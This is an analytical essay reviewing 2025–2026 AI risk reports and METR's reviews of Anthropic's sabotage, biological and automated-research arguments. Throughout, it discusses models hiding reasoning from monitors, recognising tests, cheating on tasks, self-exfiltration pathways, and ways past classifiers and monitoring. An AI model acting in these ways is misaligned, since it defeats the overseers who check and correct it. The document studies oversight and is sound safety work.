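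No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have overturned its conclusion. A critic who suspects that a report wrongly ruled out a dangerous capability needs the last two more than almost anything else. METR asked OpenAI for its criteria for ruling out a capability during the gpt-oss review that summer and didn't get them either.

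Omissions like these can change how a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so the comparison showed little more than steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than Gemini had.

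The same virology test misled readers of the o3 report in a different way. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent. The test's makers at SecureBio later recommended a version in which the model must find every correct answer, on which o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling and hidden o3's improvement over o1. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation.

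Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on "biological weapons" and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". It included no example, even a redacted one, so readers can't tell whether the questions require textbook facts or difficult planning.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all worked on STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. They accept that reasonable people would score some criteria differently, and they invited each company to dispute its scores. Reports seemed to them to have been getting more detailed.

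### Novices in a real laboratory

Even a well-reported test of how a model answers questions can't show how much the model helps people do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They registered their analysis in advance and randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI models.

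Only 5.2 percent of the group with AI (about four people) and 6.6 percent of the group without it (about five) completed the core series. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, but this fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

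These results give considerable support to the view that the danger is exaggerated. The models did well on written biology tests, but novices who used them for weeks were no more likely to finish the work than novices who didn't. High test scores therefore did not show that a novice could now do the work.

Those who are worried can reply that a comparison of four finishers with five is weak evidence either way. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher, and a 6-point increase would nearly double the novices' chance of finishing. The participants with AI also tended to get further through each task. The models date from mid-2025, and no comparable trial seems to have tested the much stronger models of 2026.

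I think the trial is the best evidence against a large uplift from the models of that time, but it is weak evidence about a moderate one. As with the 2024 study, a "not significant" result doesn't mean there was no effect. Unlike in that study, the investigators named their main outcome beforehand, so there is no need to argue about which comparison counts.

It also doesn't settle how much the need for hands-on skill protects anyone. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on "tacit knowledge", the skill that people supposedly can't get from written instructions. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complicated chemistry well enough to build a bomb. A trial in which about 94 percent of participants fail doesn't rule out a determined person like him, because it measures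 how typical novices perform and the threat comes from unusual ones.

### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

In its recent documents, Anthropic no longer relies on showing that its models can't help novices. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the threshold for helping novices, and that it could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic still called the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible", citing classifiers, access controls and security.

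The open question about capability is now whether a model could help people create new weapons worse than any that exist. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons.

Both statements can be true partly because of how the threshold is worded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such attackers. Between the February and August risk reports, Anthropic changed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model that gives attackers significant uplift would seem to meet the old wording. The new wording is more specific and may better describe what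 is dangerous. But a developer that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it needs to explain whether they would have met the old one.

The blogger thezvi (2026) worries in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the change ignores other ways AI could help. But he thinks Anthropic has taken the danger seriously in practice, with very strict classifiers on anything biological.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, rates the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It includes more of its arithmetic than most such documents. According to thezvi, Anthropic puts the chance that a given actor attempts such a weapon at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that a finished weapon is used, deliberately or by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. The resulting estimates of catastrophe range from 1 in 20,000 to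 1 in 50 per decade.

Multiplying the three low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. The published range matches these results if there are about ten actors. Readers can therefore see which assumptions they would have to dispute. Thezvi disputes nearly all of them. He thinks states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and that 5 to 20 percent looks too low given the history of laboratory accidents. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat the top of such a range as a cautious upper limit when the whole model might be wrong.

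Critics can dispute these numbers in a way that they couldn't dispute the word "low" alone. Although waiting still can't settle the dispute, a critic who thinks the first figure should be 30 percent can work out that the top estimate would then be about 1 in 17 per decade.

### Eleven months without the filters

The report's most important disclosure about biology is that Anthropic's classifiers did not block anything on the platforms its outside contractors used from May 2025, when it first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. Anthropic pays these contractors, through vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the setting also switched off the record of what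 the classifiers would have flagged.

The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. According to the report, many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning novices who want to make known weapons. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

The company then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web, and Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them. Of the remaining 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad purposes.

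This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the other 378. If none of the 30 sampled transcripts was concerning, up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been, at 95 percent confidence. Anthropic identified a red-teaming job as a route an attacker could use, and someone with that job would have had an excuse for asking dangerous questions. Reading all 378 would have taken little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges. The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed.

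Anthropic also argues that the conversations were mostly short, while serious help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained contact. Thezvi doubts this, because a single good answer might be enough for an attacker who is stuck at one or two points. Anthropic's capability tests often use this idea of a bottleneck, so it's awkward for Anthropic to set the idea aside here.

### A revised estimate, and who has checked it

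When Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, the classifiers had been off on these platforms for about nine months. Anthropic concedes in its August report that the earlier one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It originally rated the February risk from known weapons as very low and now rates it as low. It also thinks other problems of this kind are more likely than it had supposed.

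Developers rarely correct published risk estimates, and this correction was clearly an improvement in one respect, because the February rating assumed protection that tens of thousands of people did not have. Anthropic has not attached numbers to "low" and "very low" for this risk, so readers cannot tell how large the correction was, and no later event could show that the new label fits better than the old one. ai.rud.is considers the labels the least interesting part of the document and values the incident descriptions, which contain specific claims that someone could show to be false.

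Anthropic found the problem without help from an external review of its biological sections. METR's review of the February report covered only the part on automated research, and there seems to be no published outside review of the biological sections of either report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, can request one for the August report but had not done so when the report came out. Britain's AISI has tested whether the classifiers can be fooled while they are running and, in thezvi's reading, was more effective than Anthropic's other channels at finding new ways past them.

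A reviewer who had only the February report might well have missed the gap, because the report didn't mention the platforms. Applying STREAM would not have revealed it either. It would have helped to ask which traffic bypasses the classifiers, but answering that requires access to the company's systems or a truthful employee who knows.

Outsiders face a similar limit when a developer publishes evidence of actual misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) described operations it had disrupted over the previous months, including attempted biological misuse. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson collects scientists' reactions to the five biological cases. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist, saw nothing in them that people could not have done without AI, though he thought AI made the methods accessible to more people. Another scientist called the work "just basic research". Wain-Hobson objects that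 the users had hidden their identities and tried to get around the safeguards, which he thinks honest researchers would not do. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological defence, said nobody could tell from the published accounts whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme. He would want to know the researchers' publications, their institutions and who paid them.

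## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports and METR's reviews, 2025 and 2026

Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports has been most extensive on the danger that a Claude model might cause harm without anyone asking it to. METR has reviewed the company's argument about this danger three times. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that such a model, acting autonomously, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The definition excludes misuse by people and ordinary errors such as made-up facts.

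*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. The report was a practice exercise, since Anthropic's policy required a full argument of this kind only for models past its threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 was not past it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called it a risk report rather than a safety case because it described the level of risk without arguing that the risk was within a limit set in advance.

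### Three claims and nine pathways

Anthropic made three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

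Bowman and colleagues did not think these claims were sufficient on their own, so they also examined nine "risk pathways", ways sabotage could set up a later catastrophe. A model could do safety research badly in general, or undermine a particular project. It could affect future models by planting flaws in code or tampering with training data. It could leak secrets that damage the developer, copy itself out of the company's control, or keep running inside the company without permission. The last two pathways are sabotage at other AI developers and in major governments. For each pathway, Anthropic listed the factors that reduced the risk and estimated how strong each was.

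The three claims support each other less than they seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model can hide its reasoning and a 10 percent chance that it has dangerous goals. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 percent. But much of the evidence about a model's goals comes from what it does and writes, and a model that can hide its reasoning might pass those tests whatever its goals are. If the chance of dangerous goals is 40 percent among models that can hide their reasoning, the chance of both rises to 4 percent. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about this dependence.

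### METR's checklist and its one interview

Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the report on 20 August 2025, and the final report and METR's review came out together on 28 October. The team saw the unredacted text, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for autonomy. The team could also talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

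METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it graded and mostly agreed with the other two, which were about hiding reasoning and about dangerous goals.

A developer's argument can look sound only because it leaves out an awkward fact. METR therefore asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, similar to one it had used for OpenAI's GPT-5. The checklist set out ten assumptions that METR wanted to rely on, and Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. Among them were that:

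- no training had silently reduced a relevant ability;
- nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose, even in earlier versions;
- there was no known reason for its written reasoning to look misleadingly innocent;
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen;
- Anthropic was not holding back anything else that researchers would consider essential.

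Leaving a fact out of a report is easy, but denying it when asked directly is much riskier, especially if colleagues can read the answer. For this reason, METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers, which are not public.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not read the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them and other staff privately. By the time of the review, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence, because if one relevant employee in ten knew that an answer was false, it would miss this nine times out of ten, and ten interviews would miss it about a third of the time.

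METR also had to trust Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, because it could not directly verify them. METR has conceded that its review process would not withstand a developer that set out to game it.

### A wrong answer about training

The checklist was most useful where Anthropic's first answer turned out to be wrong. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and people or automated monitors can check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The reasoning is good evidence only if training has not taught the model to make it look harmless. If a developer penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing about it.

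Anthropic at first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It admitted to internal miscommunications about this, which became clear only because of METR's questions.

This correction is one of the clearest improvements that outside challenge has produced in these assessments. Readers can tell that the corrected statement is better without waiting for a catastrophe. The correction also went against Anthropic's interest, because it weakened the evidence that Opus 4 was not hiding anything. Bowman and colleagues also say that working with their reviewers supported changes in how Anthropic trains models, which were meant to make written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

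The problem continued after the change in practice. One heading in thezvi's account of the August 2026 risk report reads "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

### What the first review left unresolved

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The decrease is net, since METR also added some issues between versions. METR found no critical issues.

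Two of the three significant remaining issues concerned concealment. METR thought a model might not need to write down reasoning about bad goals, particularly if training had discouraged it from doing so. It also thought Anthropic had overstated how confident it could be that the model's good behavior did not depend on recognizing that it was being tested. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed to sabotage safety research or tamper with training data.

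Some of METR's minor objections also concern how much an experiment can prove. For example, Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught on training tasks, which could have taught the model to stop cheating or to hide it better. Anthropic argued for the first explanation because mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code. METR replied that it was unclear how the two rates would compare if the model were learning to hide its cheating, so the match was weak evidence.

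Anthropic also cited experiments in which auditors found bad behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. METR was not surprised, because the planted behaviour was common and easy to trigger. It wanted to know whether auditors would find something much rarer or more sophisticated.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough for the other doubts to matter much. That conclusion would therefore be harder to support as models improved. METR recommended that Anthropic develop ways to establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that could do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

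### The review from inside the company

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote a parallel review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman, the report's lead author, writes that the team had all the same information as the people who wrote the report. It checked the report's facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote a critique. According to Bowman, the team disputed some of the framing and METR disputed some of the details, but both agreed with the conclusion.

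The distinction is loose, but it fits what each was able to do. Insiders who can reanalyse the results are well placed to ask whether their colleagues set up the problem correctly. METR found the misunderstanding about training pressure by asking basic questions of people who were used to sharing assumptions, although the insiders presumably had easier access to the people who knew. One case is not enough to show that outsiders are generally better at this, but it illustrates the worry that staff share their colleagues' blind spots.

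METR also judged whether Anthropic had redacted too much, which the public could hardly have trusted an Anthropic employee to do. It thought the redactions were small and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic's public version described in general terms some of the redacted evidence about how Opus 4 differed from neighbouring models.

The two endorsements are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be, because METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own, and the internal reviewers' opinions may have influenced it. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every concern in either review. They thought more discussion could have resolved some disagreements, but published without waiting for consensus.

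### Claude Opus 4.6

METR's next review, of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, was quicker and more critical. METR received the report on 11 February 2026, asked about more than two dozen points, and sent back a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic shared a revised report on 3 March. On 12 March, METR published two versions of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, one for each version of Anthropic's report.

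Anthropic had dropped the pathway about leaks, leaving eight. It now made four general claims. It argued that its training was relatively unlikely to produce coherent dangerous goals, that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. It also argued that the model's limits, security and monitoring would together make ambitious harm very difficult.

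The table compares METR's two sets of grades. The issue counts for Opus 4.6 come from adding up the issues that METR lists.

| | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 16 | 15 |
| METR agreed | 14 | 9, then 10 after revision |
| METR mostly agreed | 2 | 5, then 4 |
| METR was uncertain | 0 | 1 |
| Minor issues | 17, then 9 | 15, then 9 |
| Significant issues | 6, then 3 | 8, then 6 |
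| Overall risk, in METR's view | Very low | Very low but not negligible |

METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals. Anthropic had tested the model in artificial scenarios, many of them newly generated for each test. METR expected that models could still recognise such scenarios as artificial, so good behaviour in them would be uninformative unless Anthropic also studied how often models recognised them and how this affected behaviour. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

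The other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that, with three months of work on tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Three had originally answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could also have put pressure on them. Following up with all 16 would have been a fairer check, because the other 11 could have misunderstood the question too.

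After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review, nearly all of which Anthropic could address by explaining its reasoning or narrowing a claim. One of the removed issues was that Anthropic had considered only one stage of training as a source of misalignment. METR moved from mostly agreeing with the claim about training to agreeing with it. Both major objections remained. Answering them would have required new experiments, and Anthropic had sent its revised report six days after receiving the draft review.

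In three cases, METR dropped an objection because of something Anthropic told it privately. Only one of these explanations had appeared in the report by March, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of the other two. Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment, on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, was flawed and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried about undiscovered errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

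### How much a few quiet weeks prove

METR acknowledged that it was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of ability.

How much a few weeks without an incident should count depends on the danger. If one kind of dangerous model would cause a visible incident within that time four times out of five, the absence of one cuts the odds that a model is of this kind to a fifth of what they were. A model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances might get through the same period without an incident 95 times out of 100, so the absence of one would hardly change the odds. METR's main worry was misbehaviour that tests fail to reveal, which is closer to the second case.

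Public use is better evidence about capability. Many people try to get the most out of a new model, and together they try far more approaches than a developer's testers can. If Opus 4.6 had been much more capable than Anthropic thought, someone would probably have noticed.

Either way, Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement in March therefore does not show that Anthropic's reasoning was good enough in February. The distinction would matter more for a model whose first failure could be serious.

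Quiet weeks also can't show how well Anthropic's monitoring would work against a model trying to avoid it. METR had recommended testing the monitoring directly. Two weeks after publishing the review, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### The August 2026 report and a lighter review

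In the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is. The models had become much more capable in the meantime, and Anthropic published the new rating before METR reviewed the section, so there is no good way to tell whether METR's earlier criticism contributed.

The argument had grown to eight main claims, several with subclaims. Anthropic now treated known and undiscovered misalignment separately, and it distinguished misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It also argued separately that its list of threats was sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model was low.

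Some of this corresponds to METR's earlier criticisms. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations Anthropic lists include that this claim may be wrong and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Listing these weaknesses doesn't fix them, but readers no longer need METR to learn about them.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions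 during Anthropic's publication review.

A review based on one document can only judge whether the conclusion follows, assuming the facts in the document are right. The 2025 review showed that a confident statement about training could be wrong without the report's writers knowing it. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November.

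### Whether helping makes a reviewer less independent

In 2025 METR spent two months suggesting improvements to Anthropic's sabotage risk report and then graded the result. Some METR staff had also commented informally on drafts before the official review began. One objection is that a reviewer that helped improve a report is partly grading its own work and may be reluctant to conclude that it failed. The developer also learns what the reviewer cares about and can write the next draft to match, as people in experiments do when they know their audience's views. The final count of issues is then a poor guide to how well the developer reasons without help.

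METR has endorsed Anthropic's overall rating in all three reviews, which we would expect if the objection were right, but also if the ratings were right. The detailed grades give little sign that METR was going easy on Anthropic, since it agreed with a smaller share of the claims about Opus 4.6 than about Opus 4. It also remained uncertain about the hiding of misaligned goals after Anthropic revised the report. Bowman adds that METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic, though METR does depend on the company for access.

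If METR had only read the August 2025 draft and published its opinion, the wrong statement about training pressure would probably have remained. Asking for facts seems to do little harm to a reviewer's independence, because METR had no stake in how much pressure there had been. Suggesting arguments is more of a problem, because the reviewer may later have to judge an argument it proposed.

In 2026 METR partly addressed this by publishing its review of the original Opus 4.6 report beside its review of the revised one and recommending that readers use the first. It did the same with its review of the February report's section on automated research. Readers can see what Anthropic argued before METR helped and which objections the revision addressed. In 2025 METR published only the last version of its review, so the public knows there were once six significant issues but not what all of them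 were.

Even if the first verdict is published, the second is independent only if someone who took no part in the revisions grades the final text. Neither review of the 2025 report was independent in this sense, because Bowman and colleagues had revised the report over several rounds with both METR and the internal team.

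## Has AI doubled the pace of AI research? A threshold disputed inside Anthropic's reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's argument about another danger, that AI models could speed up AI research so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Much of the dispute is about how many times faster Anthropic now improves its models. Anthropic's public argument in February 2026 hardly depended on that number. By November, METR had estimated it at about two, which is roughly the threshold in Anthropic's policy.

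### Replacing researchers or doubling the pace

Anthropic has measured its models against more than one standard. In early 2026 it asked staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at the company. Its February risk report made the broader claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to "fully automate the activities needed for R&D in key domains". Anthropic reports that it updated its policy's threshold for automated AI research between that report and the next one, in August. The two tests in version 3.4 of the policy are whether a model could affordably replace all of Anthropic's researchers, and whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation.

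A company could pass the second test long before the first. If AI assistants let every researcher finish an experiment in half the time, the pace of progress might double even though no model could do any one researcher's job. But the second test requires more judgement, because someone has to choose a measure of progress, decide what the old pace was and work out why it changed.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI lets Anthropic make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

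### A survey whose lowest answer was "under 50 percent"

By February, Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees, a survey METR also questioned in its sabotage review. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the survey in detail. The crucial question, about replacing an entry-level researcher, allowed three months for modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding. The lowest answer staff could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

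If all 16 respondents had privately put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have picked the lowest answer, which covered 0 to 50 percent, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. The survey results would have been the same if they had all put the chance at 1 percent. METR called this a significant issue and the small number of respondents a minor one. That ranking seems right, since 1,600 people picking the same answer would have left the same range. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write down any figure.

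The survey's wording also leaned towards a "no". Anthropic introduced the survey as one of its main inputs on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, the safety level above the one it had applied to Opus 4. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could lead staff to understate what the model could do, though it rated the problem as minor. In the experiments on accountability, people who knew their audience's views tended to agree with them, and the audience for the staff's survey answers was their employer.

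Even so, five employees gave higher answers. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and these gave it no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

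One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and it had counted the missing answer as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent, some only after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

METR also doubted that staff could judge this well, because of what it had learned from randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers. Those trials don't clearly support its objection. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion started by wunan took one of them to show that people overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make a "no" from staff more reassuring. But METR was especially worried about staff having to make a harder judgement, how much a model could do with tools nobody had built yet, when they might have spent little time using the model.

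The survey also could not have closed the largest gap in the argument. METR thought AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation, if AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people still chose the direction of research. METR also wanted Anthropic to argue for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research.

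### Two corrections and an ageing question

METR graded five of Anthropic's claims about automated research. It agreed with four, including the conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It was uncertain about the intermediate claim that a model's inability to fully automate research was enough to consider the risk low. Its agreement with the conclusion depended on outside evidence that had emerged since the model's release. Unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, helped but was not enough. Without the outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have called some issues critical.

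The review started on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April, one for the report as it stood and one for the text it expected Anthropic to publish next. In the second, METR assumed that Anthropic would disclose that one employee had never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements, as in the survey. Because of these expected corrections, METR dropped one significant and one minor issue.

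Both corrections make the text more accurate, as anyone with the survey could confirm, but neither changes the estimate. Addressing the remaining objections would require a new survey with better answer options and more respondents.

METR spent seven weeks on its review, and by the time it finished, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Neither version of the review applies to that model.

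### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August the question had shifted from whether a model could replace a researcher to how much AI was speeding up research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, according to the new risk report, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems. In the public report, the company said AI had produced a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It still rated the risk "low", though ai.rud.is noted that it did so with less conviction than before.

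METR read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

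The public sentence fairly described Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell whether "not yet" meant 1.2 times the earlier pace or 1.97. The survey had the same weakness in February, when "under 50 percent" could have meant 1 percent or 49. Lord Butler made a similar complaint about the British dossier on Iraq, which left out a qualification that analysts had made in private. That omission made Iraq look more dangerous, while Anthropic's made its models look further from the threshold.

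KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These two judgments are consistent, because an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low.

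Anthropic and METR may have disagreed less about the pace of research than about how sure a company should be before it declares a threshold crossed. If the best estimate of the speedup is just under two and is more likely too high than too low, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is somewhat below 50%, but far from negligible. In 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for biological weapons. By that standard, a plausible doubling would have been enough reason to treat the research threshold as crossed in August.

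### Eleven weeks of access

METR wrote its November review alongside a larger project, in which it made its own estimate. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

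METR saw an unusually wide range of data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, headcount, computing power used in training, the volume of code, spending on AI agents and surveys of staff. METR also saw records of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less computing power Anthropic needs over time to get the same result. METR had recommended in April that Anthropic track this measure. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items.

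METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew the most at the company about measuring the acceleration. The two researchers collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR reached its own conclusions, but it used Anthropic's index and scores and some of its expertise, so an error in any of these could affect both organizations' estimates.

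Still, METR's finding doesn't seem to match what it expected. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR had doubted it because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on computing power. Most, but not all, of the staff on the project now think that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's assessment.

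### From a steeper line to "two years in one"

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model using item response theory, which is also used to score school exams. In the theory's simplest form, a model of ability C solves a problem of difficulty D with probability 1/(1 + e^−(C−D)). The model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the problem's difficulty, and 88 percent of the time when its ability is two units higher. The analyst looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together.

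Anthropic added hundreds of mostly private benchmarks to the original, according to an online note titled *Epoch AI*. Anthropic's scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones.

METR drew one trend line through the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another through those since. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, for example, the ratio of the slopes is 1.9. The past year's gain would then have taken 1.9 years, or almost 23 months, at the old pace, which is why a steeper line can be described as "two years of progress in one". METR's 95 percent interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, so the past year's progress would have taken between 18 and 34 months at the old pace.

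These figures measure years' worth of points on the index and do not measure usefulness or danger. The formula does not ensure that ten points near the top of the scale matter as much to a scientist or an attacker as ten points lower down. METR acknowledges that the index focuses on tasks with easily checked answers, which could exaggerate the improvement, but also that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

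The ratio also depends on choices that the interval does not cover, such as which models to include.

| What the figure covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
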